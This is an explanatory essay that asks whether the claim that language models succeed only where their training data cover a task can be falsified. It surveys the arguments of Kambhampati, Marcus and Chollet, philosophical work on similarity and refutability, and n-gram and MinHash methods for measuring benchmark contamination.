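# Can the claim that language models succeed only where their training data cover the task be proved wrong?

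## What the coverage claim says and who makes it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model, which means running it on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Such programs now write software and pass professional exams, and they have solved some open problems in mathematics. Researchers agree on these facts but disagree about where the successes come from.

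The coverage claim is that a language model succeeds on a task because its training data contained sufficiently similar material. The rival generalization claim is that a model also succeeds on tasks unlike anything in its training data, by applying what it learned from other material. If the coverage claim is true, a high exam score mostly reflects what was on the web and is a poor guide to how the model will do on a problem nobody has written about.

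The coverage claim can be particular or general. A particular claim explains one success, for example that a model passed an exam because the questions and answers were on the web before training. The general claim is that every success has a source of that kind. Particular claims are often plausible, and a researcher with access to the data can check them one at a time. Confirming a hundred of them would not establish the general claim, because the next success may have a different cause, but one well-documented success without similar data would refute it. Both kinds of claim are causal, so they are true only if the model would have failed without the data. Finding a worked solution in the training data does not show this, because the solution may have contributed nothing.

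### Some vocabulary

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, and a number like 48,317 may take two or three. The pretraining corpus is the text used in the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. It includes web pages, books and computer code, and now contains trillions of tokens.

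Post-training is the work a developer then does to turn that predictor into a useful product. Some of it is done by hand. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, said in a June 2024 interview for Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape that each company typically employs several thousand people to write or correct answers to queries its models handle badly. Other post-training is automatic, and it produced the "reasoning models" that appeared from late 2024 on. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the model receives a synthetic problem and writes a long run of intermediate tokens before its answer. A separate program checks the answer, and training then makes sequences that ended correctly more probable. So "training data" now includes much material that was never on the web, some of it the model's own output.

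A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. It is contaminated if those questions, or equivalents of them, are in the training data, and trying to remove them is called decontamination. Contamination is the least controversial case of the coverage claim. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) altered simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty, and the models' scores varied widely. They showed how test sets leaking into the training data might explain why the same models had looked strong on standard benchmarks.

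A model memorizes when it stores particular training items or their answers, and it generalizes when it gets items right that it never trained on. A test item is in-distribution if it is of the same kind as the training data, even when that exact item is new. It is out-of-distribution if it differs in kind, for example by being much longer or using a notation that isn't in the data. There is no general rule for deciding whether two items are of the same kind.

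### One sum, two verdicts

Suppose someone asks a model for 48,317 + 26,905 and it correctly answers 75,222. Did the training data cover the task? There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, which make 90,000² = 8.1 billion ordered pairs. Nobody has had a reason to write out more than a fraction of these sums, and this one may well be absent even from a corpus of trillions of tokens. Ten-digit numbers make 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs, more than any corpus could hold. But worked additions are common, and textbooks, school websites and forums often explain how to add column by column and carry the one.

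Whether a correct answer to this sum counts against the coverage claim depends on how "similar" is defined, a choice made before anyone examines the model. It could mean the same text, the same problem in other words, material of the same kind, or merely the same method. If only the same sum counts as similar, the model may have done something its data did not cover, which would count against the claim. But if any worked addition is similar enough, the data covered this sum and every other sum, so the correct answer could not test the claim.

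In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. Its developers claimed that it could accurately multiply numbers with more than eight digits. Marcus replied that 70 percent would be great for free throws in basketball but is poor for multiplication, where a close answer is still wrong. The 50 million records could include at most 0.6 percent of the pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model that got 70 percent of such products right could not simply be looking them up. But a program that reliably applied the multiplication rule would not miss the other 30 percent. A score like that is evidence against both plain copying and a dependable algorithm, so people on either side can quote it.

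### Popper's demand

The philosopher Karl Popper held that for a claim to be scientific, it must be possible to describe in advance an observation that would show it to be false. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing close to the sun bends by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse might have found no such bending. Adler explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child, and noted that Adler's theory explained both equally well. Adler's followers saw this as a strength, but Popper saw it as a defect, because a theory that fits whatever happens gives no reason to expect one outcome rather than another. A claim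 that fails Popper's requirement may still be true, but if it is false, its holder has no way to find out.

### Retrieval, distribution and interpolation

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who comes from research on planning algorithms, gave the coverage claim its best-known phrase. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models do as "a form of universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model reconstructs a probable completion word by word, mixing and matching as it goes, so it cannot guarantee to reproduce even a text it was trained on. Searching for an answer and finding no copy of it would therefore not refute the claim. Kambhampati concedes that outsiders can hardly tell retrieval from problem-solving. He compares the difficulty to the job-interview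 question of why manhole covers are round. A good answer may have shown analytical skill the first time somebody asked the question, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

He did propose a test, though. His group gave GPT-4 problems from Blocks World, a toy domain where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, and about 30 percent of its plans were correct. The researchers then changed the names of the objects and actions. The logical problem stayed the same, and ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the change, but the wording no longer resembled anything in the corpus. GPT-4's performance collapsed. Popper could have accepted this form of the coverage claim, because a steady score under the new names would have counted against it. But Kambhampati wrote in the same essay that if further training on planning problems raised the score,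 that would only convert planning into retrieval. If he allows that reply, a better score from a later model can't refute the claim until somebody establishes what the model trained on in between.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models have improved significantly on planning problems that defeated earlier models. They attribute this to post-training, which they say partly compiles the checking program's verdicts into the model. As of July 2026, Kambhampati's working hypothesis, reported in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), is that the models still perform approximate retrieval and most of the time "probably are not learning the algorithm". He now places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. This partly revises his earlier position, since he still calls the mechanism retrieval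 but the material available for retrieval now includes whatever post-training added.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), Marcus restates an argument he dates to 1998, that neural networks can generalize within the distribution of their training data but "their generalizations tend to break down outside that distribution". The word "tend" makes this a claim about reliability, so refuting it would take consistent success outside the distribution, not just one example.

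His main evidence was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In experiments by researchers at Apple, Anthropic's model Claude solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80 percent of the time and with eight almost never. Marcus found this all the more embarrassing because code that solves the puzzle is freely available on the web. But this is also a problem for the coverage claim, because the model failed even though the method was there for it to learn. Marcus must therefore mean something narrower by "within the distribution" than "the method appears somewhere in the data", perhaps puzzles of roughly the usual length. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes the evidence. He told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models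 from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem.

Marcus has not revised his view. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he still found "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization". In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus grant that some models have correctly solved open problems in mathematics, but still describe what the models do as increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus names other sceptics, among them Judea Pearl, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun. His list is evidence only that they doubt language models reason well, and a person can doubt that without holding that similar training data explain all the models' successes.

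Chollet's version depends on a distinction between skill and intelligence. Enough data can produce skill at a task, but intelligence, as he uses the word, is the ability to work out a solution to a problem one has not seen before. In the interview with Carroll, he described a language model as a very complicated curve fitted to data points. It can generalize somewhat by interpolating between the points, "but not that much", and developers who want good performance have to cover the range of likely queries densely. He said the models seem creative only because no person has read their training data, and that "if you had seen everything, they would not surprise you."

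Nobody can carry out that last check on trillions of tokens, but Chollet's account can be tested in other ways. He held that correcting a model's answer to one query doesn't fix its answers to others in the same category. If training a model on a few corrections fixed the whole category, that would be evidence against him. Chollet also created ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles meant to be new to every model. Carroll put people's success rate on it at about 80 percent and language models' typically at 20 to 30 percent. Those were models from mid-2024, before the first reasoning model came out, so we can't judge current models by those scores or by Chollet's remarks in that interview.

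### The case for generalization

Kambhampati, Marcus and Chollet all accept that models get unseen items right when those items are close enough to the training data. The generalization claim must be stronger than that, and the best argument for it is about the kind of solution that training favours.

Both sides can start from the same arithmetic. Kambhampati's slides for a 2024 tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, compare a language model with a table of counts recording how often each sequence of tokens occurs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sequences of 3,000, the table would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with some 14,000 digits. The network on the slide has 176 billion parameters, too few to store the table, so it approximates the table with a vastly smaller function. That function also gives probabilities to sequences that never occurred, which Kambhampati explains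 by saying that it learns to "cluster" over "similar" sequences (his quotation marks).

We have reason to expect models to learn something better than clustering. Each training example changes the parameters a little. According to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on the theory of learning, a solution that works for many examples is strengthened by all of them, whereas a memorized answer is strengthened only by its own example, so the shared solution tends to develop first and dominate. In the addition example, a procedure for carrying lowers the model's error on every sum in the corpus, while storing the answer to 48,317 + 26,905 lowers it only on that sum. If the network can represent the procedure, training should favour it.

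Proof that a model memorizes does not defeat this argument. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found about a decade ago that image-recognition networks could memorize entirely random labels, yet networks with that capacity did well on new images when trained on the true labels. The essay also describes "benign overfitting", in which a model memorizes the oddities of its data but follows the general pattern everywhere else. The careful form of the generalization claim is therefore that language models learn general procedures from their training, even though they memorize a good deal of it and do not always generalize as one would hope. Given a brainteaser that resembles a famous one but has a much simpler solution, models often produce the famous answer. The claim can accommodate this failure if it is read as benign overfitting, a local distortion around a much-repeated text. But that reading also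 lets people who hold the generalization claim dismiss failures on tasks close to the training data, much as Kambhampati can dismiss successes that follow more training.

Bubeck is less guarded. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and he told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The crudest form of the coverage claim fails in this case because an open problem has no published solution to copy. Defenders of the claim can still reply that the necessary methods were in the literature. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's intermediate tokens instead of the originals.

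Popper's demand that a claim be refutable also applies to those who reject the coverage claim. Showing that many apparent successes were copied from the training data would not refute the statement that models sometimes succeed without similar data. The statement becomes testable when someone specifies the task and the excluded material in advance, for instance by predicting that a model whose training data contain no sum of numbers longer than four digits will add five-digit numbers with 90 percent accuracy.

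## Why the claim cannot lose until "similar" is defined

To exclude material in advance, a researcher needs a rule for which training items count as similar to the test item. People who credit a success to the training data seldom state one, perhaps because similarity seems obvious. Without a rule, a defender of the coverage claim can always find something among trillions of tokens that resembles a solved problem in some respect. An opponent can also call almost every success new by choosing a strict enough rule for similarity.

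### Any two things are alike

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that any two things have some property in common. If sharing one property were enough to make things similar, everything would be similar to everything. No two things share all their properties, so requiring that would make nothing similar to anything else.

Goodman showed that counting shared properties also fails to define similarity if a property is just membership of some class of things, because every pair of things then shares the same number of properties. An exam question would have as many properties in common with a sonnet as with its own answer key. In a universe of four objects A, B, C and D, four classes contain both A and B: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Every other pair also shares four classes. With n objects, each pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes,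 because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in the class or out of it.

Satosi Watanabe proved a formal version of this, the "theorem of the ugly duckling". Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion absurd and looks for an assumption to give up. One candidate is the assumption that every class corresponds to a property. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this does not make them alike, as *Two Conceptions of Similarity* points out, following the philosopher David Lewis. Only a sparse set of properties makes things similar. That is a fair reply to the theorem, but somebody still has to choose the set, which Quine (1969) called "the unpromising task of settling what to count as a property".

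Goodman thought that which properties count toward similarity depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in, a passer-by may notice the shape and color of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about where they are going, so two suitcases can be alike to the pilot but not to their owners. Judgments of similarity in training data also depend on the purpose. A copyright lawyer comparing two passages looks for matching words, while an examiner wants to know whether a student who has seen one question could answer the other.

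Goodman applied the same point to prediction. Wherever the next measurement on a graph falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones, so it will resemble them in some respect. Goodman could therefore promise that the future will be like the past, though he couldn't say in what way. If someone says that a model's next success will resemble its training data but doesn't say how, their prediction can't fail either.

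His remedy was to name the respect in which two things are alike, which makes the word "similar" unnecessary. For example, instead of calling two sums similar because they use the same digits, we can just say that they use the same digits. For the coverage claim, this means replacing "sufficiently similar" with a property that a researcher could look for in a corpus.

### Skinner's subtle properties

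In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, published eleven years before Goodman's essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) made a related complaint about a working scientific theory. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to explain what people say by the stimuli in front of them and their history of reinforcement, two terms he took from experiments in which rats pressed a bar for food. He held that when someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting controlled the response.

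Chomsky asked what Skinner would say if the person had instead remarked that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting had controlled that response. Chomsky wrote that properties are "free for the asking" and that "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response", so the theory could accommodate any remark but predict none. A defender of the coverage claim does the same thing if he waits for a model to solve a problem and only then decides what in the corpus was similar to it.

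Chomsky also described how a theory like this can look better supported than it is. If any physical event counts as a stimulus, nobody has shown that behavior follows lawfully from stimuli. If only events with a lawful relation to behavior count, the law is true by definition and covers very little of what people or animals do. He argued that Skinner relied on the narrow laboratory meaning to seem scientific, but on a loose, metaphorical one to claim broad scope. It is easy to do the same with training data. Someone can cite documented cases in which a model had seen the exact test questions, then stretch the phrase "similar data" to cover a newly solved mathematics problem for which nobody has found any matching text.

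Chomsky complained that Skinner never specified how much similarity, or what kind, made two events instances of the same unit of behavior. A defender of the coverage claim could specify both and then search the training corpus, because it is a finite collection of files that somebody holds. A defender of Skinner could not run such a search, because nobody can recover everything a person has heard since birth.

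Chomsky's review gives only limited support to the generalization claim. He wrote that the new sentences we understand are not related to familiar ones by any simple notion of similarity, but he added that talk of "generalization" here is empty. At the end of the review, he objected that students of language learning had used this word for a step that contains "just about everything of interest". Saying that a model generalized, without saying from what material to what task, also explains nothing.

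### A formula that holds for every model

A mathematical result might seem to settle the matter in favor of the coverage claim. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from an older kind of learning program, the kernel machine, which keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them using a similarity function called the kernel. He proved that a network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce the error, can also be written as a similarity-weighted sum over its training examples:

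y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

Here y(x) is the trained model's output for a new input x, and x₁ to xₘ are the training inputs. K measures how alike two inputs are, each aᵢ is the weight of one training example, and b is the output the network would have given before training. The similarity function is

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The gradient ∇y(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each parameter went up slightly. The product of two gradients is large when the same parameter changes move both outputs in the same direction. The integral adds up these products over the course of training.

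The proof follows training step by step. An error on the training input xᵢ shifts the parameters along ∇y(xᵢ), and that shift changes the output for x by an amount proportional to ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ). Summing these output changes over all examples and all steps gives the difference between the trained output and the initial one. Domingos then divides each example's total contribution by K(x, xᵢ) and calls the quotient aᵢ.

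That last step is the weak point. In an ordinary kernel machine the weights are fixed after training, but here each aᵢ is calculated for a particular x and changes when x changes. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the dependence "difficult to interpret". It matters because any function can be written as a sum of this form if the weights can vary freely with the input. For any function f and any K that is never zero, the weights aᵢ = (f(x) − b) / (m K(x, xᵢ)) make the m terms add up to f(x) − b. We therefore learn nothing about a model from the mere fact that its output can be written as such a sum. Domingos's theorem does have content, because training determines his weights.

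Courtois and colleagues offer a cleaner version that skips the division. The weights then depend only on the training example and the moment in training, but the similarity function differs from moment to moment. They also extend the result from infinitely small training steps to finite ones, with an error term that depends on the squares of the step sizes. Domingos wrote that the result probably also holds for the more elaborate variants of gradient descent that developers often use, but that this had not been proven.

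If the formula does hold for every network trained by gradient descent, it holds for one that has learned to carry digits and adds every pair of numbers correctly. It also holds for one that has stored a table of sums and fails on all others. The coverage claim is false of the first network and true of the second, so we cannot use the formula to decide between that claim and its rival.

K is also a strange measure of similarity for a defender to rely on. Nobody can calculate it until the model has been trained, so it cannot define coverage in advance. Domingos also points out that inputs can be close under K but far apart in any ordinary sense, as the peaks of a sine wave are. A new problem might then count as similar to training items that share almost no words with it, and people who believe in generalization would agree. Courtois and colleagues did find networks that performed poorly on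 inputs too unlike their training examples, in a task that involved recovering a shape from its boundary. That is evidence about those networks, but it came from testing them on such inputs.

### When every test item counts as new

The opposite mistake is to define similarity so narrowly that almost nothing is covered. A well-known example is the geometric definition used in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021). Under this common definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates when it lies outside. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band pulled tight around them. An image made of 1,000 numbers is a point in 1,000 dimensions, and the hull of a set of such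 images is the corresponding solid in that space.

Balestriero and colleagues use a theorem about points drawn evenly at random from a ball in d dimensions. If there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, the probability that one more random point lands inside their hull tends to zero as d grows. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, though the theorem describes a limit, so this is a guide rather than an exact bound. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about a million training images of 150,528 numbers each. Photographs aren't random points in a ball, but the researchers also checked real image collections and found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they used more of each image. They conclude that current models are nearly always extrapolating.

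This is a poor argument against Chollet's description of language models as curves that interpolate between data points, because a point can be outside the hull without being new in any interesting sense. For any number of points on a circle, the hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so any further point on the circle lies outside it, even one between two very close neighbors. Balestriero and colleagues ran a more elaborate version of this, with data along a one-dimensional path through many dimensions, and the number of points they needed still grew exponentially. The hull also includes things that nobody would call familiar. If the data include a photograph of a cat and one of a truck, their pixel-by-pixel average is inside the hull by definition.

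Whether test data count as similar to the training data also depends on the coordinates chosen. Balestriero and colleagues took an image-recognition network that describes each picture by 512 numbers and selected some of these at random. With 10 of the numbers, 90 percent of ImageNet's test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. For the same images and network, the share dropped to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a space of 64 learned features.

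Being outside the hull doesn't make an item out-of-distribution. As *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, data in many dimensions concentrate near the boundary of the region they occupy, so even ordinary test items from the same source as the training data usually fall outside the hull. If a definition calls all of these items new, every correct answer on them counts as support for the generalization claim. Balestriero and colleagues reasonably conclude that the hull is no guide to how well a model will generalize.

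### Four versions that forbid something

Between these extremes, people mean at least four different things when they say the data covered a task. Each meaning gives a different version of the coverage claim and rules out different results.

| Version | What counts as similar | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | The same text or image, exactly or with small changes | Success on an item when the data contain no copy or near-copy of it |
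| Same-task | The same problem in other words, or one whose solution also solves the test item | Success on a problem when neither it nor an equivalent problem is in the data |
| Same-domain | Other material of the same kind, style or format | Success on a kind of material that is absent from the data |
| Same-method | Material that contains the methods or component skills the task needs | Success on a task when a method or skill it needs appears nowhere in the data |

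"Success" has to mean a score clearly above chance, because a model that guesses will get some items right whatever it trained on.

The near-copy version rules out the most and is the easiest to refute. A correct answer to 48,317 + 26,905 counts against it if neither that sum nor a slight variant is in the corpus. The same-method version is much harder to refute. A researcher would have to show that a necessary method is missing from the data entirely, but a task can often be done in several ways, and each may appear in the corpus under another name. Data that cover a task under one version may also fail to cover it under a version further down the list. The sum 48,317 + 26,906 is a near-copy of the original but a different task with a different answer, and a corpus can contain thousands of olympiad geometry problems without the trick that one particular problem needs.

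A small experiment shows how one result can refute some versions of the claim but not another. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, trained a small language model on strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings that break the second rule, such as abaa, which have a probability of exactly zero in the training data. In 43.7 percent of cases, the model still completed the string with equal numbers of a's and b's.

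The untrained network never managed this, but it is a rather weak comparison, because a trained model has at least learned what the strings look like. Still, the near-copy version of the claim rules out reliable success on strings this unlike the training data, and 43.7 percent is hard to reconcile with that. The result is compatible with the same-method version, since every training string had matching numbers. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two further models, one with extra examples that discouraged matching and one with extra examples that encouraged it. All three models predicted ordinary strings equally well but behaved very differently on the odd openings, so a good score on familiar material does not determine what a model will do on unfamiliar material.

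### Fixing the prediction before the test

To make any of the four versions refutable, a defender has to fix four things before anyone sees the results. The first is a similarity measure, a rule that gives each pair of test item and training item a score, such as the share of word sequences they have in common. The second is a threshold, the similarity score above which a test item counts as covered. The third is the set of test items, and the fourth is a prediction of the model's test score on the items below the threshold.

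The coverage claim and the generalization claim both predict that a model will do better on items that resemble its training data, because both allow that relevant practice helps, so this result doesn't favor either one. They differ on items with low similarity. There, the coverage claim predicts scores close to guessing, while the generalization claim predicts scores well above guessing, though perhaps lower than on familiar items. A model that gets 90 percent of covered items and 50 percent of uncovered ones right has benefited a lot from similar data, but its successes on the uncovered items contradict the coverage claim.

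A low score on unfamiliar items is hard to interpret because unusual problems also tend to be difficult. People may write less about hard problems because few can solve them. Removing the similar data and retraining the model keeps difficulty constant because the test items stay the same. The coverage claim predicts that success on those items will mostly disappear, while the generalization claim predicts that much of it will remain, even if some is lost.

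Suppose a test has 200 questions with four choices each, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. A researcher scores each question's similarity to the training data from 0 to 1. A defender of the coverage claim sets the threshold for "similar" at 0.8 and predicts that the model will do no better than guessing on questions below it. Eighty questions score below 0.8, so the defender expects about 20 correct answers on them. The model gets 56 right, or 70 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 59 to 80 percent, well above 25 percent, so the prediction has failed.

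Now suppose the defender looks at the results and decides that 0.8 was too strict. At 0.6, only 10 questions remain uncovered, and the model solved 6 of them. The score is still 60 percent, but with so few questions the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent, which is consistent with both a model that barely beats guessing and one that solves nearly everything. At 0.4, no uncovered questions remain, so the test can no longer refute the claim, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

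An opponent of the claim can also move the threshold to get the result he wants. If he raises it to 0.99 after seeing the scores, all 200 questions might become uncovered. Every correct answer would then count as generalization, even if the model had seen the same question with one word changed. Neither side can do this if both agree on the threshold before seeing the scores.

### Revision or rescue

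A threshold fixed in advance can still be changed later. Perhaps 0.8 was a bad choice, or the measure missed paraphrases. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists are often right to keep a theory after a contrary result and change one of the assumptions around it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846, observers looked where that planet should be and found Neptune. Lakatos called this kind of change progressive, because it predicts something new that could turn out to be false, and called a change degenerating if it only accommodates the contrary result.

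Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have turned out differently had the claim been false. In the invented example, the test with a threshold of 0.4 had no questions left for the model to answer. The coverage claim would have passed whether it was true or false, so passing is not evidence for it.

A defender may revise the claim after a failed prediction if the new version rules out a result that the next experiment could produce. A defender whose prediction failed at 0.8 may say that the measure overlooked paraphrases, provided that he then adopts a measure that catches them and predicts a low score on a fresh set of questions. Moving to a different version of the claim, as from near-copies to whole styles of picture between two studies of the image model CLIP, can be legitimate for the same reason. Saying that the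 corpus is enormous and must contain something similar somewhere is not a legitimate defense, because it rules out no result. The same standard applies to the generalization claim. If a model fails on the uncovered items, supporters of that claim can't just promise that a larger model will succeed, but must say how large it has to be and on which items it will succeed.

### "Three plus five equals"

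Critics of the sceptics often cite an example from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system trained only on the form of language (its marks or sounds) cannot learn what language means. An appendix shows five continuations of the words "Three plus five equals" by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. *Climbing towards NLU* concludes that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

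The paper doesn't define "pure", but it earlier defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Under that definition, the prediction was bold and soon failed. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, came out the same year and correctly answered all the additions of numbers below 100 in its developers' test when given some worked examples in the prompt.

However, this prediction did not follow from the coverage claim. "Three plus five equals eight" must be among the most common sums in written English, so anyone who held the near-copy version should have expected a language model to complete it. Bender and Koller expected failure even though the text was there, because they thought the training data lacked a connection between the text and something outside it, in this case arithmetic. The success of later models therefore counts against their claim about what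 text alone can teach, but it can't refute the near-copy version, which predicts that success.

Mayo's standard also shows why the appendix was weak evidence from the start. The experiment was a reasonable test of GPT-2, which would probably have got at least one of five attempts right if it could add three and five. But it was hardly a test of "any pure LM", because GPT-2 would have failed in the same way whether or not larger models could succeed.

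Some ways of defending the prediction now are better than others. A defender could say that a pure language model is one whose training text contains no worked arithmetic. This changes the claim considerably, but it is a legitimate revision because somebody could train such a model and see whether it adds. Or the defender could say that later models memorized the small sums. Bender and Koller discuss memorization elsewhere in their paper. They say that a system without meaning would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response, but that memorization might still earn high scores on tests that don't expect perfection. That reply can also be tested, because it implies that the model will fail on sums too numerous for the corpus to contain. A defender could instead reply only that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding. This may well be true, but it is still a rescue,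 because Bender and Koller took wrong answers as evidence for their view and can't then treat right answers as irrelevant.

The paper's authors made a revision of their own. They had imagined a language model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub and then asked to run a program. They said it would fail because the code alone contains no information about what programs do when they run. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, short programs that list inputs with the expected outputs. The authors granted that a model could conceivably learn from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. This revision is acceptable by Lakatos's standard because it forbids something new: a general-purpose model with no such equipment should not learn to run Java from unit tests.

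### Closed data and claims of machine reasoning

In *The Refutability Gap* (2026), MIT mathematician Elchanan Mossel applies Popper's demand to the other side. Mossel argues that recent claims that language models reason or discover new science are not refutable, because outsiders cannot check them. The training data are mostly private, so outsiders cannot search them for a supposed discovery. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports usually omit failed attempts and the conversation with the model, which might show that a scientist supplied the key idea.

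He would accept a discovery by an AI system as scientifically valid only if four things were public:

- the exact code that trained the model
- the full training data, indexed and searchable
- the model's architecture and parameters
- the complete record of prompts and responses that led to the discovery

Mossel gives the example of a study in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems, but many had known solutions or partial results in the literature. Without a searchable index, he sees no way to tell whether the system found a solution itself or retrieved one.

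The argument is strong as a complaint about evidence, but it overstates the logical point. The claim that a result is new is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because one earlier document containing the result would refute it. The claim that the training data contain something similar is harder to refute. Finding a match would confirm it, but a failed search would refute it only if the searcher could check the whole corpus using a fixed rule for what counts as a match. Closed data therefore make both claims harder to test, especially the claim about coverage.

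One of Mossel's own cases also shows that outsiders can sometimes refute a claim of discovery without seeing the training data. In 2023 researchers announced that GNoME, an AI system for chemistry, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Experts later used their knowledge of chemistry to show that a significant portion of these were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

Mossel endorses a version of the coverage claim. He cites a study in which researchers changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, describes the resulting drop in scores as a collapse, and calls it strong evidence that the models perform "approximate retrieval". But if it is impossible to establish that a model reasoned because its training data are closed, it should also be hard to establish that it retrieved. He can fairly say that the drop counts against the models having a dependable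 general method. Steady scores would not have refuted even the near-copy version of the claim, because the changed problems are near-copies of originals that may well be in the training data.

Mossel's four requirements would make the coverage claim much easier to test. A researcher with the training data could search it for similar items, and one who also had the training code could remove those items and retrain the model. A fixed copy of the model would let others repeat the test. The transcript would show whether the person asking had supplied the method, in which case the success would be due to neither the training data nor generalization. But Mossel concedes that a discovery could be in the data in a different formulation or language, where even a search of the disclosed data might miss it. A defender of the claim would therefore still have to choose a similarity measure and a threshold.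 Otherwise, if a search found nothing, the defender could still say that the similar material must be there in some other form.

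## Counting matching text, and whether the count predicts success

The similarity measure that takes the least computation is a count of the text that a test item and a training item share. A program can make such counts over trillions of tokens, and developers use them to report how much of a benchmark was in their training data. The count suits the near-copy version of the coverage claim. It is useful for the other versions only if the same problem or method is usually expressed in the same words.

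### N-grams, substrings and MinHash

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Suppose each word is one token and a test question contains the sentence "Anna had three green apples and bought five more." Its nine words form seven 3-grams ("Anna had three", "had three green" and so on) and five 5-grams. Suppose the training data contain "Anna had three green pears and bought five more." The two sentences share four 3-grams but no 5-grams, because every run of five words in the test sentence includes "apples".

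A researcher who sets n at 5 will therefore conclude that the data don't cover this item, although anyone who can work out how many pears Anna has can do the same for apples. With n at 3, the sentence about pears matches, but so does "The museum sold a painting and bought five more", which shares two 3-grams with the test sentence and doesn't help with the sum. If one shared n-gram counts as a match, no value of n gets both cases right, because both training sentences match up to n = 4 and neither does from n = 5. Requiring two shared 4-grams would separate the two sentences here, but not if Anna's pears had been ripe instead of green.

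Substring matching applies the same idea to an unbroken string of characters. A program can search quickly with a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text starting there. Looking up a passage is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. OpenAI used a 50-character substring rule for GPT-4, and Meta used 8-grams for Llama 3.

MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them directly. The overlap is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two combined. For the apples and the pears at n = 3, this is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. A hash function assigns each n-gram a fixed but random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest of all ten numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the ten n-grams, and the two documents have the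 same minimum exactly when it belongs to one of the four they share, so with 100 hash functions, about 40 of the minima will match. This makes it practical to look for near-duplicates among billions of documents, but the method still compares only n-grams.

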